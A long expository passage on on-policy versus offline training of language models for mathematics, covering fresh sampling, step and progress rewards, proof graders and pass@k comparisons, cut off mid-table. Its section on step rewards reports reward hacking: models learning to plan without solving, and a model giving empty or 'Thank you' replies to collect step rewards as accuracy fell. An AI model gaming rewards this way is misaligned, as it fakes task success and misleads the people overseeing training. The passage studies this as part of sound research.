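### Fresh samples and negative updates

Online and offline methods often differ in more than their data. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separates fresh sampling from the "negative gradient", an update that explicitly lowers the probability of some responses. Common methods combine these two features differently.

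| Source of responses | Training only raises probabilities | Training also lowers probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Fine-tuning on preferred responses | DPO, IPO |
| Current model | Repeated fine-tuning on the best samples | PPO, GRPO |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that fresh sampling and a negative gradient each help and work best together, especially when the best responses are improbable under the starting model. In their explanation, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model to raise the probability of all good responses at once, while fresh sampling or a negative gradient lets it move probability quickly onto a few of them. This quick shift helps accuracy but could also eliminate alternative strategies.

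They tested how fresh samples affect training by using artificial rewards based on response length. In one task, shorter responses received higher rewards. In another, the reward was highest at the average length in the data, which the starting model already produced often. PPO collected between 64 and 256 responses at a time and used 64 for each update, so the last update on the largest batch used responses from a model three updates old.

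Smaller and fresher batches led to faster learning and shorter responses in the task that rewarded brevity, but made little difference in the task that rewarded average length. The advantage of fresh samples was largest in a third task, which also rewarded brevity but used preference data whose lengths differed greatly from the starting model's responses. Fresher samples also gave better results with two other algorithms when the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on general instructions.

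A delay of three updates slowed learning in these experiments, but a delay of up to 100 did no visible harm in the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues. The effect presumably depends on how far the model moves between refreshes, which is determined by the size of each update as well as the number. It also depends on the algorithm. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO could train eight times on the same responses with little loss in performance, probably because its clipping excludes responses whose probability has changed too much. Fine-tuning on the best samples improved with a second update on each sample but got worse with many more.

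These results suggest that fresh sampling should help most with strategies that are rare at the start, such as strategy C, but the length experiments support fresh sampling only where many small improvements lead to the best response, not where the model has to find an unrelated idea. A reward for length is much easier to follow than a reward for correct answers. If a slightly shorter response earns slightly more, the model can learn from almost every batch how to increase its reward. Strategy C earns nothing until it appears in a sample, so the model can't reach it through small improvements that are each rewarded.

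### Is it easier to check than to produce?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that online and offline training give the same result under idealised assumptions. Its experiments examine whether the two differ in practice because recognising a good response is different from writing one. They use DPO to train Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise posts, with the same settings for online and offline training.

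For online training, the team trained a reward model on the stored pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post for the reward model to rank. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries by 10 to 12 points in win rate, and this lead stayed roughly constant when the team trained on smaller fractions of the data. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the stored pairs did. Neither online version used new human labels.

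The paper attributes this to a generation-verification gap, meaning that the rule for recognising a good response is simpler than the policy for writing one. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a limited set of preference pairs can train the reward model more reliably than it can train the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training searches among all policies.

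According to this explanation, online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than writing. The paper tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** Writing becomes a much simpler task, and the online lead shrank to about one point at most.
- **Overlap with a human summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a response shares, in order, with a reference summary. To predict it exactly, a reward model would have to know the reference summary of every post. Online training brought no improvement.

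Both results fit the explanation, but they could also have other causes. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a stored data set can cover them much better. In the test with ROUGE-L, the reward model may have given poor labels because it had no access to the reference summaries.

The results of Tang and colleagues on shuffled data are also hard to explain by an easily learned reward alone. A learned preference model had already labelled those data, yet offline training on them remained well behind online training on most tasks. If the reward were the whole explanation, the order of its labels should not have mattered so much. The two studies used different losses and models, so this evidence is not decisive, but it suggests that the optimisation process also plays a part.

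One control in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* comes close to the situation in mathematics. The starting model wrote all the stored summaries, and GPT-4o, which was also the judge in the final evaluation, labelled them. Online DPO with a learned reward and samples from the starting model then did about as well as offline DPO. But when the samples came from a model already trained with offline DPO, another round improved performance.

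### What carries over to checked mathematics

The three studies that tried to explain why on-policy training helps relied mostly on chat, summaries and artificial rewards. Their online methods scored new samples with a judge fitted to existing preferences. The new samples therefore added no information about what people prefer, yet they still helped.

In mathematics, the answer checker provides new information because it can judge solutions unlike any in the stored data. Part of the online advantage in mathematics may therefore come from this information, which the studies of chat excluded by design. The argument that rewards are easier to learn than policies is also much less relevant, since a team with an answer key doesn't have to learn a reward. Checking also takes little effort, so in practice a team can label millions of new solutions.

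The limits of learned judges also only partly apply to mathematics. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, both online and offline policies eventually got worse as they moved further from the starting model, because they exploited errors in the learned preferences. An answer checker doesn't have this weakness, but it still accepts bad reasoning that ends in the right answer.

The findings about timing apply best to mathematics, because experiments there support them directly. Online rejection sampling gained its lead late in training, and semi-online DPO still worked with moderately old samples. The findings about closeness to the starting model also have some support in mathematics, where models learned more from their own correct solutions than from those of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini.

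The relative size of the gap between offline and online training is also similar in chat. Lanchantin and colleagues ran the same comparison there with a learned reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 21.3% to 38.3% with offline DPO and to 60.1% with online DPO. Offline training achieved 44% of the online gain, compared with 44% to 56% on the three mathematics tests. The same mechanism may operate in both settings, although two different causes could also happen to produce gaps of similar size.

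Improvement in chat does not imply improvement in mathematics. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained the model online on chat alone, its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by training four copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, whose solutions are checked. All four would use the same loss, number of updates, number of labelled solutions, and rule for replacing the reference model.

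| Run | Who writes the solutions | Who labels them | Order of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Starting model | Answer checker | Random |
| Fresh | Current model | Answer checker | As written |
| Shuffled | Copied from the fresh run | Answer checker | Random |
| Learned labels | Current model | Reward model fitted to the stored run's data | As written |

Coverage would explain the advantage of fresh samples if the shuffled run matched the fresh run, but the order of those samples would be essential if the shuffled run did no better than the stored run. The run with learned labels would test whether the checker's verdicts on new solutions matter. It uses no more information about correctness than the stored run, so a result close to the fresh run would support the account in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A result close to the stored run would mean that the advantage depends on the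 checker's new verdicts.

The team would need to do every run both with fine-tuning on correct solutions only and with DPO on correct and incorrect ones. If order mattered only with DPO, the cause would be how training suppresses mistakes. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show whether the differences exceed the normal variation between runs.

Accuracy alone would not show whether any run had made a rare strategy common. To test this, the experiment would need problems with strategies that a program can recognise, as in the forward and backward arithmetic of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, and a starting model that uses one of those strategies at a known low rate. If the model used it once in 10,000 attempts, a million stored solutions would contain about 100 examples, and the experiment would measure which kind of training makes better use of these examples. At a rate of one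 in 100 million, the stored solutions would have only a 1% chance of containing even one example. Success in the fresh run would then depend on whether training on other strategies had made the rare one more likely to appear.

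## Do step rewards improve on-policy training?

When a model trains on its own new solutions, step rewards can credit the good steps in a failed attempt, which a check of the final answer can't do. This might help on problems the model rarely solves. In published experiments, step rewards usually speed up training, but some models have learned to collect them without solving the problems.

### An early comparison

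Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K problems. For process feedback, they fine-tuned the model on people's step-by-step solutions. For outcome feedback, they showed it only five worked examples, then trained it on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Each model attempted every test problem 96 times and gave its most common answer.

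The model trained with process feedback gave a wrong final answer on 22.3% of problems, compared with 23.5% for the model trained with outcome feedback. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among correctly answered problems, human raters found a wrong step in 11.4% of solutions from the process-feedback model and 19.8% from the outcome-feedback model. These estimates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 4.8% and 7.9% when counting only errors that both raters marked, and 18.0% and 31.7% when counting errors that either rater marked.

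The process model in this comparison imitated people, so the result provides little evidence about step rewards. The team tested step rewards separately, starting from the fine-tuned model and varying how it chose new solutions for training. One version kept solutions with correct answers, and another kept the solution that an outcome reward model scored highest. A third built each solution step by step, choosing the best of 96 candidates for each step according to a reward model trained on human step labels.

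| Training after fine-tuning | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, most common of 96 | Wrong answers, 96 weighted by a reward model | Reasoning errors in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answer check | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Step reward model | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The step reward model showed no clear benefit over the outcome reward model. With 96 weighted attempts, the two differed by 0.2 points, or about three test problems. One likely reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps without step labels. Its scores after each step agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely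 lead to right answers. The step reward model was also trained on only 1,560 labelled solutions, so more labels might have improved it.

### Rewarding progress towards a solution

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure how much a step helps, and not whether it is correct. They use a second policy, the prover, to finish solutions from different points. A step's reward is the change in the prover's chance of success:

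$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)=Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)-Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, $s_h$ the problem with the solution so far, and $a_h$ the next step. The quantity $Q^{\mu}$ is the probability that the prover reaches the right answer after that step. In practice, a network called a process advantage verifier learns to predict the change. Training then weights each step by

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$$

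where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the progress reward. A helpful step can therefore become more probable even if the solution later fails. Restating the question earns no progress reward, because it doesn't change the prover's chances.

The prover has to differ from the model being trained. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards already credits a step according to how it changes the model's own chance of success, so if the prover were the same model, the step reward would only make the same update larger. A very weak prover fails from almost every point and a very strong one succeeds from almost every point, so their success rates barely differ between good and bad steps.

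Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem from a certain point. A good next step raises this to 10% and a bad one lowers it to 2%. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the model $K$ attempts and count a success if any is correct.

| Attempts per try, K | Prover's chance before the step | Reward for the good step | Reward for the bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the model itself) | 5.0% | +0.050 | −0.030 |
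| 4 | 18.5% | +0.158 | −0.108 |
| 32 | 80.6% | +0.159 | −0.330 |
| 256 | almost 100% | almost 0 | −0.006 |

The best $K$ depends on how hard the problem is. When Setlur and colleagues used progress rewards to guide a search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or 32. The prover can be weaker than the model it helps. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both itself and a 9-billion-parameter model, so the gains did not come from copying a stronger teacher.

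Models of both sizes reached test accuracies more than 7% higher on MATH with progress rewards than with outcome rewards alone, and learned five to six times as fast, measured in training iterations. The verifier also needs its own training data, which the team collects by sampling many continuations of partial solutions.

The same experiments offer some evidence about whether step rewards extend the range of problems a model can solve. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model solved more problems after training with progress rewards than after training with outcome rewards. From 64 attempts onwards, the outcome-trained model did worse than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues also selected problems that the fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. With only 16 or 32 attempts, a model trained with progress rewards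 solved substantially more of these than one trained with outcome rewards.

It is unclear how much of this last gain came from training, because the main text describes a search that combines the trained model with the verifier, while the figure caption describes ordinary repeated sampling. A model may also be able to solve a problem it has failed 256 times. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. If training raised its success rate to 5%, it would have an 81% chance of solving the problem within 32 attempts, even without a new strategy.

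Progress is also hard to measure on very hard problems. Nearly all of the prover's attempts fail even after a correct step, so the step appears to make no progress. Other step labels based on sampled completions have the same problem.

### How models exploit step rewards

Step rewards can also make training collapse. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) attribute this to the usual way of assigning credit, which adds a step's reward to the rewards of all later steps. The total then depends on the number of steps as well as their quality.

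A solution from a real training run illustrates this. The model writes three steps of planning and then six steps of calculation, four of which are wrong. A reward model scores each step. The table compares the usual sum of these scores with the paper's alternative, in which the worst step dominates.

| Step | Reward | Credit from the sum | Credit when the worst step dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
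| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step rewards are summed, an update makes all the planning more probable and all the calculation less probable. If the model had stopped after the third step, its total reward would have been 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. Models in these experiments learned to plan without solving the problem.

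The alternative, called min-form credit assignment, makes a solution worth as much as its worst step. Steps up to that point receive the lowest reward as their credit, and later steps receive nothing. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by rescaling the rewards before adding them:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

A low temperature $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the lowest reward. The training runs used $T=0.1$. The table uses $T=1$, which concentrates the weight less, but even at this temperature every step loses probability and the first wrong step loses the most.

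The team trained its step reward model on OpenAI's PRM800K labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates. After 80 updates, it averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training. With min-form credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. It needed about 30% as many updates as training with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. The next table shows average accuracy on the five tests at each run's best checkpoint.

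| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer checks | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step rewards | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step rewards, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Combining step rewards with answer checks gave the highest score for every model, but its five-point lead over answer checks alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a test of 40 problems. Without that test, the lead would be 0.6 points. AIME 2024, the hardest test, shows no clear benefit from step rewards. On its 30 problems, the three models together produced 15 correct answers after training with answer checks, 13 with step rewards and 16 with the combination.

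Min-form credit, which judges a reply by its worst step, delayed exploitation of the reward model but did not prevent it. After 270 updates with step rewards alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to give empty replies or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you", and its step rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The reward model scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it did not penalize these replies. Using the worst step's score doesn't help when a reply's only step is harmless and scores well. In the main runs, checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

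*DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking and the cost of retraining as reasons for not using step reward models. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, describe three obstacles and report that DeepSeek reached similar conclusions:

- Steps are hard to define and to judge. Even a wrong step can help if it rules out a dead end.
- The reward model has to change with the policy, but new step labels are too expensive to collect during training. Estimating them by sampling takes about ten times as many solutions as judging whole answers.
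- Training a separate reward model beforehand takes additional data and computing power.

These are reasons to doubt that step rewards are worth using in a large run, but they don't settle whether reliable step rewards would help.

### Updating the judge from answer checks

Cui and colleagues propose a method called PRIME that needs no step labels. Its reward model is a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, which gives each token the reward

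$$r_\phi(y_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}$$

The token rewards add up to DPO's implicit reward for the whole solution. PRIME trains $\pi_\phi$ so that this total predicts whether the final answer is correct, and the formula determines how the total is divided among the tokens. With β = 0.05, a token that is three times as probable under $\pi_\phi$ as under the reference model receives a reward of 0.055.

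In each round, PRIME samples four solutions to each of 256 problems and checks the answers. It discards problems that were too easy or too hard, updates the reward model on the remaining solutions, and then trains the policy on token rewards and answer rewards together. Because the reward model is updated on every new batch, it can adapt as the policy produces unfamiliar solutions. Cui and colleagues found this updating essential. A reward model they had trained in advance on extra solutions gave worse results than one that started as a copy of the policy.

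"Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards" compares PRIME with the same algorithm using answer checks alone, on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 45.7% on five mathematics tests, and the run with answer checks alone averaged 42.4%. Both solved six of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. PRIME needed about 40% as many updates to reach the same reward in training.

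Cui and colleagues continued the PRIME run to 592 updates but report the comparison run only up to 240, so it is unclear whether answer checks alone would have caught up. *Stop Summation* suggests they might have. It reports an average of 48.9% on five mathematics tests for the final PRIME model, and 48.0% and 48.3% for two models trained from the same base with answer checks alone. The models differ in training data and duration, so this comparison is only suggestive.

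PRIME's step rewards also contain no outside information about which steps are good, because the reward model can only generalise from checked answers. If the filter removes problems on which all four solutions fail, the reward model never learns from those problems. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), on which PRIME builds, found that adding step labels did not make such a reward model better at picking correct solutions.

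### Grading whole proofs

Checking the final answer doesn't work when the task is to write a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward. The grader lists the problems it finds and gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The score covers the whole proof, so it isn't a step reward, but it depends on the reasoning.

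The team first trained the grader to match mathematicians' scores. The reward covered only the score, so the grader could invent errors without penalty. The team therefore trained another grader to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the original grader's reward by this rating. The average quality of the error reports, as rated by the new grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate.

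The proof-writing model also has to grade its own work. Its reward, apart from a check of the format, is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ the model's own score, and $m$ the quality of its self-assessment. A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and explains the flaw well receives 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect receives nothing. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the full reward of 1.

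As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find. The team had the grader examine each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm the errors it reported. Proofs with confirmed errors received the lowest score, and proofs with no valid objection received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels fully replaced human ones, so the grader could keep learning alongside the writer.

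With a large search at test time, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs in both cases. The search began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 gradings of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of revision. These results show that a trained grader can support very strong mathematical reasoning. However, Shao and colleagues don't report a matching run with step rewards or results for the starting model under the same search, so it is unclear how much training expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

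### Partial credit when every solution fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every solution is wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, address this with partial credit. A judge compares each wrong solution with a reference solution and finds the first error. If $q$ is the share of the solution before that error, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(q-\gamma)}}$$

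and a correct solution still earns 1. With β = 10 and γ = 0.5, a five-step solution earns 0.73 if the first error comes in step four and 0.05 if it comes in step two. The group now contains a difference to learn from.

Partial credit could help with much rarer solutions than progress rewards can. In the ten-step example, with a 0.3 chance of getting each step right, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.01% chance of containing a complete solution, but a 99.7% chance of containing a correct first step. A reliable judge could therefore guide the model from the first update. However, the reward depends on the share of correct steps, so the model could raise it by adding trivial steps before a mistake. A ten-step solution that fails only at the end would earn 0.98, almost as much as a correct one.

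Chen and colleagues compared the method with GRPO on nine sets of reasoning problems, using models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The method raised average performance, mainly in the early and middle stages of training, when groups with no correct solution are common. The gains varied across the tests. Their proof shows faster learning in a two-step problem with a perfect judge, but it doesn't show a higher final level of performance. The judge doesn't have to solve the problems itself, but it uses reference solutions, which supply information that an answer check lacks.

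### Faster learning or greater reach

Three teams using different kinds of step reward found that they speed up learning, so the evidence for that benefit is fairly good. The evidence that step rewards make new solution strategies reachable comes mainly from the hard problems in *Rewarding Progress*, and a higher success rate on known strategies could explain that result. Zhao and colleagues distinguish training that improves behaviour within a model's reach from training that makes new behaviour reachable, and they allow that strong guidance during on-policy training can do the latter. A reliable step judge could plausibly provide such guidance, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

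A decisive test would start with problems that a model fails to solve in 16,384 attempts, which implies a success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. One copy of the model would train with answer checks, and another with the same checks plus step rewards. The first copy would have to train until it stopped improving, because after a short run, a copy that learns six times more slowly can seem unable to solve problems that it would solve with more training. Both copies would then attempt the problems the same large number of times, without help from the step judge.

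The team would also have to check the reasoning behind every correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce about 16 correct answers in 16,384 attempts. If the copy with step rewards still solved more problems with valid reasoning, step rewards would have expanded the range of problems it could solve, but if the other copy eventually caught up, the rewards would only have saved time.

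*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that step reward models should be judged by their effect on the policy that learns from them, as this test would do. The test should also include a third copy whose step rewards come only from checked answers, as in PRIME. If only the copy whose judge had access to human labels or reference solutions gained new abilities, the likely cause would be the judge's outside knowledge rather than step rewards as such.

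## Does on-policy training solve problems the starting model cannot?

A trained model solves many problems that its starting model usually gets wrong, but the starting model might also have solved them on the tenth attempt or the thousandth. Researchers therefore compare the two models' pass@k at large k. As the number of attempts grows, the starting model should catch up if training only made rare successes more frequent, but stay behind if training made new problems solvable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated.

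### Comparing two models over many attempts

Evaluators sample $n$ solutions to each problem, use the number of correct ones to compute an unbiased estimate of pass@k, and average the estimates over all problems. With one correct solution among 1,024, the estimate for that problem is 25% at k = 256 and 100% at k = 1,024. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, so a pass@k curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

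Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.1%, but its pass@1024 is $1-0.999^{1024}$, or about 64%. If training raises the success rate to 10%, the trained model has an 81% chance of solving the problem within 16 attempts. The starting model therefore seems unable to solve the problem when each model gets 16 attempts, even though it would probably solve it within 1,024.

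The curves for a whole test can cross. Suppose the starting model solves each of 100 problems in 1% of its attempts, while the trained model solves 70 of them in half of its attempts and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 35% of the problems on average and the starting model solves 1%. From 120 attempts per problem onwards, the starting model solves more on average.

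Pass@k curves have three limitations. The most obvious is that a wrong solution can end in the right answer. On AIME, a model that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%.

Training can also raise a model's score by making its solutions shorter. Evaluators stop a solution at a maximum number of tokens and count it as wrong if it is unfinished, so the starting model may fail on a problem it would have solved with a higher limit.

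Finally, "unsolved" means only that every attempt made has failed. The table shows the highest success rate compatible with a run of failures, at 95% confidence.

| Failed attempts | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

Chance alone can therefore produce "newly solved" problems. If two identical models each have a 0.2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, each model will solve about 40% of the problems within 256 attempts. The second model alone will solve about 24% of the problems, and the first alone will solve another 24%. A fair comparison has to count the problems that only the first model solved as well as those that only the second solved.

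### The crossing curves

*DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning could raise accuracy without raising pass@k. The first systematic study was *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had trained using verifiable rewards. The tests were GSM8K, 500 MATH problems, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. They sampled 128 solutions per problem from each model on most tests and 1,024 on AIME and AMC, with up to 16,384 tokens per solution.

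The trained models were ahead at small k, but the starting models overtook them at larger k, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME results began almost 30 points ahead of their starting models but eventually fell behind. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with images and in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

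Very few problems became solvable only after training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) puts the share of problems solved only by the trained model in this study at 0 to 1% on AIME 2024 and MATH. In a list of about 50 programming problems, one was solved only by the trained model and four only by the starting model.

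Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The table shows results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on the MATH problems.

| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
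| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on Omni-MATH and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. With 128 problems per step, the model had by then trained on each problem about 29 times, so repetition may explain some of the decline. But with Reinforce++, one of five other algorithms in the study, pass@256 ended about half a point above the starting model's on both tests.

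Less varied output explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Sampling 32 solutions per problem during training instead of eight also helped a little. A weak KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Liu's "no free lunch" theorem is one explanation for why the curves cross, but it requires strong assumptions.

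Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the starting model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is per token under a model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had perplexities under the starting model that were typical of the starting model's own more probable solutions. This is weak evidence about single steps, because perplexity averages over all tokens. One token with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%, so a solution could have a typical perplexity even if it depended on a step that the starting model almost never generates.

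### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that lucky answers inflate the starting model's score. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning and confirmed its reliability with manual checks. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its starting model at every K up to 1,024.

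They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. In large groups, GRPO's average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct reasoning},\qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for faulty reasoning}$$

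where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p$ = 10%, α = 90% and β = 5%, these are +2.24 and −0.25. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average, even though each lucky solution receives as much credit as a sound one with the same answer. But this only works if the model already samples some correct reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they examined the problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and the curves still crossed on the 18 that remained. On the hardest of these, the starting model had sound reasoning for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six.

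However, judging solutions by reading them is difficult. Yue and colleagues print two starting-model solutions as correct, but one contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and reaches the right answer of 73. The method is sound, so the model had a suitable strategy, but a strict judge would reject the solution. How far the starting model catches up can therefore depend on whether judges accept a sound method with errors in the calculation.

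### Does longer training change the result?

The best-known contrary finding comes from *ProRL*, a May 2025 preprint by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues. Its title states that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning after training and suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few domains and stopped before real exploration could begin.

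That is a reasonable objection to experiments with a few hundred steps on one kind of problem. But Wen and colleagues add that the same work acknowledged a decline in pass@k, and in Yue and colleagues' experiment, more steps made the decline worse. Longer training may need more varied problems to improve pass@k.

Total scores can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total did not show the gain. This evidence seems to support both sides, although chance accounts for some of the changes in each direction, as the example of the two identical models shows.

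### Finishing, reliability and reach

In an unreviewed, single-author preprint from October 2026, Yang examined where the gains in single-attempt accuracy come from. Yang compared 20 published models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their starting models, all of which were "thinking" models that already wrote long chains of reasoning. Each model made eight attempts at every problem under several token limits, including the limit used in its own training.

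If a model finishes a share $f$ of its solutions and a share $a$ of the finished ones is correct, its accuracy is $fa$. Writing $f'$ and $a'$ for the trained model, the change splits into

$$f'a'-fa = \underbrace{(f'-f)\,a'}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f\,(a'-a)}_{\text{reliability}}$$

Suppose a starting model finishes 60% of its solutions and gets 70% of the finished ones right, while the trained model finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right. Accuracy rises from 42% to 67.5%. Finishing more solutions accounts for 22.5 of the 25.5 percentage points gained, and getting more of the finished ones right accounts for the other three.

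Yang separates out a third part, called reach, for problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Reach is the trained model's score on these problems minus the starting model's score on the problems that the trained model failed in the same way. The subtraction corrects for chance, but it also lets real losses cancel real gains.

No model's net reach exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. The maximum was on 276 recent competition problems, where it is equivalent to solving about six problems every time. On 500 MATH problems, net reach never exceeded half a percentage point. With token limits of 4,000 and 8,000, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. The next table shows average gains on 300 physics problems at each model's own training limit.

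| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
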